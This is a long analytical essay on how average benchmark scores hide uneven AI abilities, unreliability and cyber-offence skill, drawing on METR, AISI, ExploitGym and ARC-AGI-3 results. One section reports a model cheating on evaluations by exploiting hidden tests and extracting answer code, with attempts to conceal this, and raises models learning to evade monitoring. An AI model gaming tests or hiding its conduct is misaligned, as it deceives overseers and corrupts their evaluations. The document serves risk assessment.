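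They also say that catastrophic actions rarely depend on a single narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and domain knowledge. So they recommend tracking the floor of a model's abilities as well as its peaks, and treat a rising floor as an early sign that dangerous peaks may follow. titotal argues similarly about world domination. Morris and colleagues call for research into how any of these measures relate to real harm.

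A weakness in long-range planning can block an AI's route to causing harm, but a weakness in recognising bad intentions removes a safeguard. *On Jaggedness* (2026) gives the example of an AI that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at evaluating moral intent. Morris and colleagues give a similar example of a model that is strong at cyber-offence and weak at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In both examples, the weakness would lower the model's average score while making it more dangerous.

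### Do abilities rise together?

An average would be a much better guide to danger if models that were good at one thing were usually good at everything, and on public benchmarks they largely are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

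Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common cause. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for a set of very hard maths problems to 0.30 for a set of PhD-level science questions, so it works as a measure of general capability. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists have long used "general intelligence" in this sense, to refer to correlations between abilities.

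The second component was only a little larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks and poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all Claude models. The remaining components looked like noise. Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one.

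A general factor makes a model's average score informative about its ability at a particular task, but the average can still rank two models wrongly. Suppose two models are one standard deviation apart in their average scores, and that average scores correlate with exploit writing at 0.73, the figure for a typical pair of benchmarks. The model with the better average should then be ahead at exploit writing by 0.73 standard deviations. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, the model with the worse average still has about a 22% chance of being the better exploit writer, so a regulator who used the average alone would misrank about that share of such pairs.

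The true error rate for current models may well be higher. Epoch AI warns that correlations are inflated when benchmarks cover many years of releases, because a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on nearly everything. That difference doesn't help anyone choose between two models released in the same month.

A strong general factor is also compatible with extreme jaggedness. Suppose three models complete 20%, 30% and 40% of office tasks and write working exploits 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The two skills are perfectly correlated, yet all three models resemble agent B. Jaggedness compares each model's skills with the human pattern, whereas Epoch AI's analysis compares models with each other, so it can't detect unevenness that all models share. The general factor therefore makes it less likely that a weak model will be the best hacker of its generation, but it doesn't show that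 a model that is bad at expense claims is also bad at hacking.

The Epoch AI post gives two possible explanations for the correlation. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. The post cites the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at math.

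In the deep world, dangerous skills would improve with general capability even if nobody trained them. They would improve mainly where developers spent money in the contingent world, but this offers limited reassurance because coding has been one of developers' main targets, and writing exploits draws on much of the same knowledge.

### Time horizons outside software

Time horizons allow different skills to be compared on one scale because they measure tasks by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them for nine existing benchmarks. The best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. A model that could do 100-minute programming tasks half the time might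 therefore have the same success rate only on website tasks that take a person one or two minutes.

Those figures are for models from early 2025, and the weak domain was improving about as fast as the strong ones. A 50-fold increase in horizon takes between five and six doublings, or a little under two years at four months per doubling. METR likewise estimated that computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving was improving more slowly, with a doubling time of around 20 months.

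METR calls any single benchmark's result fairly noisy. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The cause of the computer-use gap is also unclear. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures in OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, which suggests that a small, fixable problem lowered the whole score. But agents did about as badly in the other, WebArena, where they receive the web page's structure and don't have to aim at pixels.

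The pattern fits Toner's account of why models do worse with office portals than with code. It is also a reason not to treat METR's better-known horizon as a measure of general ability. METR's latest estimates, published in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are based mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR calls AI abilities jagged and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even among tasks in its own suite that take people a similar time, between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third.

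The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives separate results for each risk and no overall score. In cybersecurity, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In autonomy tests, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On open-ended biology questions, models overtook people with PhDs in early 2024.

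The same report describes uneven abilities within a single domain. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, even from high-level instructions. But they struggled to design the plasmid from start to finish, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Someone who could join the sequences correctly would have got considerable help from a model that failed the complete task.

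AISI's cyber trend has become steeper since then. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or increasing 2.8-fold per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six-fold per year. The later estimate, published in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), covers models since late 2024 and uses an 80% success threshold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

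It couldn't tell partly because the test had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

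AISI calculates from METR's data that software time horizons were doubling every 4.2 months over about the same period, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber. Cyber skill therefore looks like part of a broad improvement in work with code, which suggests that developers would struggle to build a model that is excellent at programming but very bad at exploits.

Ability also varies within cyber tasks. In July 2026 AISI reported that an open-weight model had roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. An average cyber score would hide the difference between skill at single steps and the ability to combine them, which the execution form of the claim is about.

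### A weakness that lasted six months

In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark on which the best AI models scored close to zero. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by trying things. The designers avoided language and outside knowledge, and tested the games on members of the public to check that people could solve all of them, most in a few minutes.

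Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on games that ordinary people finish in minutes. Yet METR (2026) put the same model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning that it could do about half of a set of software tasks of that length. That estimate includes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The 0.50% score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so it isn't the share of games the model completed. A model that solves a level in twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, so a model that solves levels inefficiently can score very low. Even so, the contrast shows very uneven abilities.

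This weakness was also short-lived. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone relying on the weakness to limit what AI could do could have done so for only about six months. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison shows the change in the best available score between two dates rather than one model's improvement.

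*On Jaggedness* explains why a weakness like this makes a poor safety margin. People who judge AI by its worst performance always see slow progress, because every model so far has made basic mistakes somewhere. Worst-case scores are a lagging indicator of danger, however cautious they seem, because a very uneven model's best skills will be far beyond human level by the time its worst skill reaches that level.

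OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, is a more direct example. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. The software developer Simon Willison lists its score on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, as 78.5%, and Astra got 100%. The weaker and stronger scores both rose from Sol to Astra, as they did between the two Gemini models.

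ARC Prize objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence". *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models automate a domain when the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Unevenness that looks random would then reflect where developers had data, checkable answers and a reason to invest. If so, someone could predict which domain models will excel in next by looking at training budgets, and an average across tasks would add little.

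It is hard to say whether Astra's result fits that account. ARC Prize describes it as meaningful progress towards generalisation, and Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels under its best setup. But *ARC-AGI-3* also describes evidence that developers had trained models on data from the two earlier versions, deliberately or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the puzzle colours without being told it. ARC Prize keeps the official test games private to make such shortcuts harder. A score alone can't show whether a model improved on a weak task because it became better at learning or because its developer prepared it for that kind of game. Only better learning would be a reason to expect improvement on other weak tasks without targeted preparation.

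### How the setup changes the score

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, on the same day. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, while its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, so part of its apparent lack of ability was due to lost memory. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same kind of change tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

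ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare developers, since everyone gets the same interface. For risk, the relevant score is closer to the best that anyone can get out of the model, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral harness. AISI says that its token cap and simple agent software understate what models can do, and its 2025 report found that the best outside software once raised success on a coding benchmark by almost 40%. A weak result from a basic setup is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

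The choice of tasks can affect the results just as much. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR's original suite for having very few tasks between two and four hours long, with cybersecurity contests making up most of the samples in that range. A developer could have raised its model's supposedly general horizon by training on hacking puzzles, while one that limited cyber training for safety reasons might have appeared to lag in general ability. METR has since enlarged the suite, but METR (2026) acknowledges that it contains relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

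There is no neutral list of tasks for measuring how uneven abilities are. Morris and colleagues consider building profiles from cognitive abilities, from practical skills or from what people actually use AI for. Cognitive abilities give a manageable ten to twenty categories but could miss skills that have no human counterpart. Practical skills are closer to real work, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. Exploit writing wouldn't stand out in either profile, because it would be part of a broad category such as reasoning in the first and one entry among thousands in the second. Aggregate leaderboard scores also contain substantial measurement noise, as *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out, so some differences in rank don't reflect differences in ability.

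### From a test to a real target

Agents may also do worse in real use than their highest benchmark scores suggest. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same domain, because benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, so developers can train on similar ones. METR's own tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking. Agents did substantially worse when METR assessed whole pieces of work, not just whether they passed the automatic checks. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

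AISI's narrow cyber tasks are similarly self-contained, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. Its results support the claim that models can find and exploit weaknesses, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a failed attempt is to end the attack.

The gap between tests and reality is probably smaller for exploits than for most skills. An exploit that works on a private copy of a program should generally work on the same version elsewhere, unless the target has extra protection. There is no similar assurance that a wedding plan that does well in a test will work for a real wedding. This is another reason an agent's dangerous skills could carry over to real settings better than its ordinary ones.

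Even a perfect profile of an AI's abilities wouldn't show how much harm each one can do. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from computer occupations for the benefit and the added risk of using AI with an expert in charge, and human experts checked a subset. On a scale from 0 to 5, the occupations' average benefits ranged from 2.70 to 4.13, and their average risks from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics and document management had almost equal benefits, but risks of 3.58 and 2.69. The ratings are the models' judgments, and the risk score combines possible harm to individuals, organisations and society. Independently of the exact numbers, the paper argues that better models should make fewer mistakes, so the risks from incompetence may shrink, while the risks from people who attack or misuse the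 models can persist or grow.

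## Repeated runs: what an average success rate hides

Most benchmark scores don't show whether an agent would do the same thing if it tried a task again. An agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next, and a failure can be harmless or seriously damaging. For example, two agents might each complete 80% of file-management tasks, but one fails by putting files in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them.

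*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to argue that a success rate alone gives too little information about how an agent behaves. The paper takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turns them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
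|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether they use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives changes in data formats and tool interfaces |
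| | Prompt | How much survives a rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the actual outcomes |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
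| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks have the agent change bookings and issue refunds under an airline's rules. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

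Each agent attempted every task five times. It also faced reworded requests, altered data formats and a 20% chance of a fault at each tool call. After a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a separate language model checked the transcript for broken rules.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over about two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

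Outcome consistency was low for every model, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but rewording a request sometimes lowered accuracy a lot.

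Other metrics improved more. Recent models, especially Claude models, estimated their own success rates more accurately, and the newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. On GAIA, however, models did not get noticeably better at identifying their own wrong answers.

These results support Narayanan's view that capability is outpacing reliability, at least on these two benchmarks with a single agent setup on each. But part of the flat trend may come from the metrics, since most models already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures and had little room to improve. The consistency measure also has an odd property that matters for dangerous skills.

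### When failure counts as consistency

If an agent completes a task with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Outcome consistency is one minus the variance as a fraction of that maximum:

C = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)².

The formula gives high scores to agents that usually repeat the same result, whether that result is success or failure. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.81, and so does one that succeeds 5% of the time. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0, while one that never succeeds gets a perfect 1.

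Rabanser and colleagues want a consistency score that doesn't simply repeat the accuracy score, and a firm can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks. But the score can fall as an agent becomes more dangerous. If an agent's success rate at writing a particular exploit rises from 5% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.81 to 0, even though it is ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. A similar effect may have held down the consistency trend, since a model that starts to solve tasks it used to fail will at first solve them only sometimes. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

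Consistency does contain information an attacker would want, because it shows whether another attempt is likely to end differently. Of the two hypothetical hackers discussed earlier, the one with a 5% chance against any target scores 0.81, and the one that always breaks into the same 5% of targets scores 1. Only the first gains from retrying against the same target, but the difference between their scores looks small.

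Five runs per task are too few to tell these hackers apart on a single target. The first would fail all five attempts 77% of the time, and the second usually fails all five too. Small samples also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 for consistency on average over five runs, because five runs can't split equally between successes and failures.

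### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in it.

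This is a sensible choice, but their separate safety score has a similar problem. It is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations).

The language model that checks the transcripts rates each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the rating into a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Only the worst violation in each task counts.

Suppose one agent commits a minor violation, such as a slightly wrong refund, in four tasks out of 100. Its safety score is 1 − (0.04 × 0.25) = 0.99. A second agent commits one severe violation in 100 tasks, such as deleting a customer database, and its score is also 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99.

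No violation can count for more than four minor ones, because the maximum weight is 1. If a wrong refund costs $100 and a lost database costs $1 million, the expected losses are $4 per task for the first agent and $10,000 for the second. An agent that shut down a hospital would get the same weight as one that deleted the database. The cap may be tolerable for an airline's help desk, where the possible damage is limited, but the scale can't show how much worse a catastrophe is.

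The two parts of the score are more informative than their product. The first agent has a compliance score of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.75. The second has 0.99 and 0, and the harm score of 0 shows that its one violation was severe. Rabanser and colleagues credit the product to Kaplan and Garrick, although Kaplan and Garrick argued against reducing risk to that one number.

The study is also about agents doing legitimate work. It leaves out adversarial attacks and uses "safety" narrowly, to mean limited damage when an agent fails. An agent that writes a working exploit for a criminal hasn't failed at the task, and a more reliable agent would serve that criminal better. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

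### Rare failures and small samples

Engineers in other industries have long dealt with systems that usually fail harmlessly but occasionally kill people. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) review how those engineers' methods apply to AI. They write that AI agents commonly show heavy-tailed severity, meaning that most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. They call mean task success on its own the least informative form of evidence, because it hides what the agent did along the way, how many chances it had to fail, whether its failures were linked and how bad they were.

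Heavy tails also make the average severity hard to estimate. Suppose 999 failures in every 1,000 cost $10 and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010. But someone who observes 100 failures has a 90% chance of seeing only the $10 kind, and would then underestimate the average by a factor of about 100.

Running the 26 τ-bench tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If the runs were independent, an agent that did something disastrous in 1% of runs would have a 27% chance of getting through all 130 without a disaster. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the real chance of missing the problem is probably higher. Aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

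Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where severe failures are most likely. For an agent, these might include corrupted memory, malicious web pages or a target it has no permission to touch. They also suggest giving an agent credit for stopping and asking a person when it can't finish a task safely. In an ordinary success rate, stopping counts as a failure, so an agent can score lower for preventing an accident.

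Counts of real accidents are hard to compare because they depend on how much people use a system. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when four companies' self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by raw counts gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Few organisations record an equivalent of mileage for AI agents, such as hours of work or number of tool calls.

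### Random and systematic errors

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting nonsensically. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a question every time has high bias, while one whose answers vary from run to run has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when every error is systematic and 1 when every error is random.

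They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear.

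Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would somewhat reassure people who fear long harmful plans. If an agent took up a harmful aim at random in 1% of its sessions, the chance of it having that same aim in all ten sessions a plan required would be 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion.

But 1,000 sessions would still include about ten with a harmful aim. If the agent is skilled enough to write and use an exploit within one session, it doesn't need to remember the aim the next day. A person who misuses the agent can also keep it on the same goal by repeating the instruction every morning. Randomness across sessions therefore protects people much better against plans that take many sessions than against harm that a skilled agent can do in one.

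Random errors aren't a sign of low ability either. In the coding experiment, each unit test either passes or fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, equals p. By this measure, errors are almost entirely systematic for a model that passes 5% of the time and almost entirely random for one that passes 95% of the time. For a given test, a larger random share of error means that a retry is more likely to work.

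Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. They warn that an agent often can't average over several attempts in the real world because it can't undo its actions, though an attacker can still practise on a private copy.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had earlier proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability doubles while that fraction falls from 60% to 40%, effective capability still rises by a third.

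Several critics think the paper claims too much. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper's presentation shifts between the technical and everyday definitions of incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but distinguishes at least three kinds of failure within it, with different causes and fixes.

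The tasks in the study also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals matched the tasks well. They expect systematic error to dominate as models improve if developers train them on a badly chosen goal. Such a model might, for example, learn to get a high test score by any available means.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are also based on repeated runs, about eight per task for most models according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so the modeled odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so cutting task length to about a fifth quadruples the odds.

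For an illustrative agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and a ratio of exactly five, the curve gives these task lengths:

| Success rate | Task length for a skilled human |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.4 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 20% | 25 hours |
| 5% | About 150 hours |

An employer who needs 99% success could trust this agent only with tasks that would take an expert about a minute, while a criminal who can retry and accepts 5% success might consider tasks that would take an expert most of a month. The 80% horizon is the more cautious figure for deciding what work to give an agent, but even the 50% horizon may be too low for estimating what an attacker could do with it.

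The ends of this table are extrapolations, and a different curve would change them a lot. The 5% figure could also mean that the agent always completes a few long tasks, in which case retrying the others wouldn't help. Even the 80% horizons are uncertain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that they should perhaps be about 20% longer, but found it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

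### Scoring a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) reported a bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

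METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval was so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

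METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer because a program that only appears to work is useless. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skills as attacking other software. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of tasks honestly. One fails the rest, while the other breaks into the scoring system. Both score 50%, even though only the second has shown a potentially dangerous skill.

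How often a model cheats is also a poor measure of that skill. A test environment may be much easier to break than a well-defended server, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. A model might also be able to break the scoring system but not do so.

Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating and the attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch more serious misalignment too. This fits the claim that unreliability limits harm by making misconduct easier to detect. But METR would not automatically be reassured if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

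## Security tests: agents that find and exploit software flaws

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's test environment without being asked to. In security tests, researchers ask agents to break in, so the results are better evidence of how well agents can attack. The tests differ mainly in how many of the steps leading to harm they include.

| Type of test | What the agent has to do | What the test usually leaves out |
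|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle | Solve one self-contained problem | Choosing a target and using the access |
| Exploit for a known flaw | Turn a flaw in real software into a working exploit | Finding the flaw and using the access |
| Simulated network | Work through many computers to reach a final goal | People defending the network |
| Live network, with permission | Find flaws in systems that people use every day | Normal defences and real damage |

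If the execution form of the claim is right, agents that solve puzzles should still fail when a test includes more of the attack.

### Isolated puzzles

Agents have improved quickly at isolated puzzles. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tracked this progress in a late-2025 assessment, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The best scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Models may have seen public puzzles during training, so Irregular also keeps a private set. On the hardest private puzzles, models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% a few months later.

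AISI's results are similar. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. About a year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores from a later evaluation: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

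On these scores, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 look almost equally skilled. But when researchers gave both models 898 real flaws to exploit, GPT-5.4 succeeded 54 times and Opus 4.7 only seven.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Those counts come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of exploit writing so far. Of its 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use.

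The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program. The agent has two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit that runs code without permission, and it proves success by retrieving a secret it couldn't otherwise read. AI judges then check whether the exploit used the flaw the researchers supplied.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off some standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. They then gave each model another try at the tasks it had solved, this time with the protections on.

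| Model | Solved using the supplied flaw | Broke in by any route | Solved again with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The best model succeeded on only 17.5% of the tasks, a rate far too low for an agent that files expense claims, but it still produced working exploits for 157 real flaws, with one attempt at each. The rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, and Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task.

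The score also leaves out break-ins through a flaw other than the one supplied, which an attacker would still value. Mythos Preview had 69 of these and GPT-5.5 had 90. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was hopeless and searched for a new one. Wang and colleagues reasonably exclude these break-ins because they want to compare models on the same flaws. If every break-in counts, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 tasks to 16.

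Results also varied by kind of software, which the total doesn't show. Mythos Preview did better overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 12 for Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel tasks an especially important sign of advanced skill, so someone worried about attacks on Linux servers would have reason to rank GPT-5.5 higher.

The protections stopped most of the attacks, cutting Mythos Preview's successes by 71%, GPT-5.5's by 82.5%, and those of the four weakest models to zero. This is good evidence that ordinary security engineering still works against AI. It is less reassuring about the best models, because 45 successes with protections on is three times as many as Opus 4.6 had with them off.

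A low success rate can mean an agent gave up too soon. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 but used far less compute. When the researchers gave two models a longer time limit of six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours.

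Failed attempts cost little. GPT-5.5 used an estimated $34.55 of computing per task on average, or about $31,000 for all 898 tasks. It succeeded on 120 of them, so each working exploit cost roughly $260, including the failed attempts.

Ordinary users could not have got these results from GPT-5.5, because the researchers had special access with the safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters and ordinary prompts, the model produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. This supports the access form of the claim, but the protection comes from the filters, not from the agent's unreliability. That protection also doesn't extend to models that people can download and run themselves. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, solved only four tasks, but in July 2026 AISI found that newer open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released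 four to seven months earlier.

### Three hundred servers

A real-world attacker has to work out which flaw a target has. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this when given only a server's network address. They chose 30 known flaws in free and open-source software and put each one on ten servers. Half of the servers also ran one secure service and half ran three, so the agent had to work out which service was vulnerable. It succeeded if it gained control of the server.

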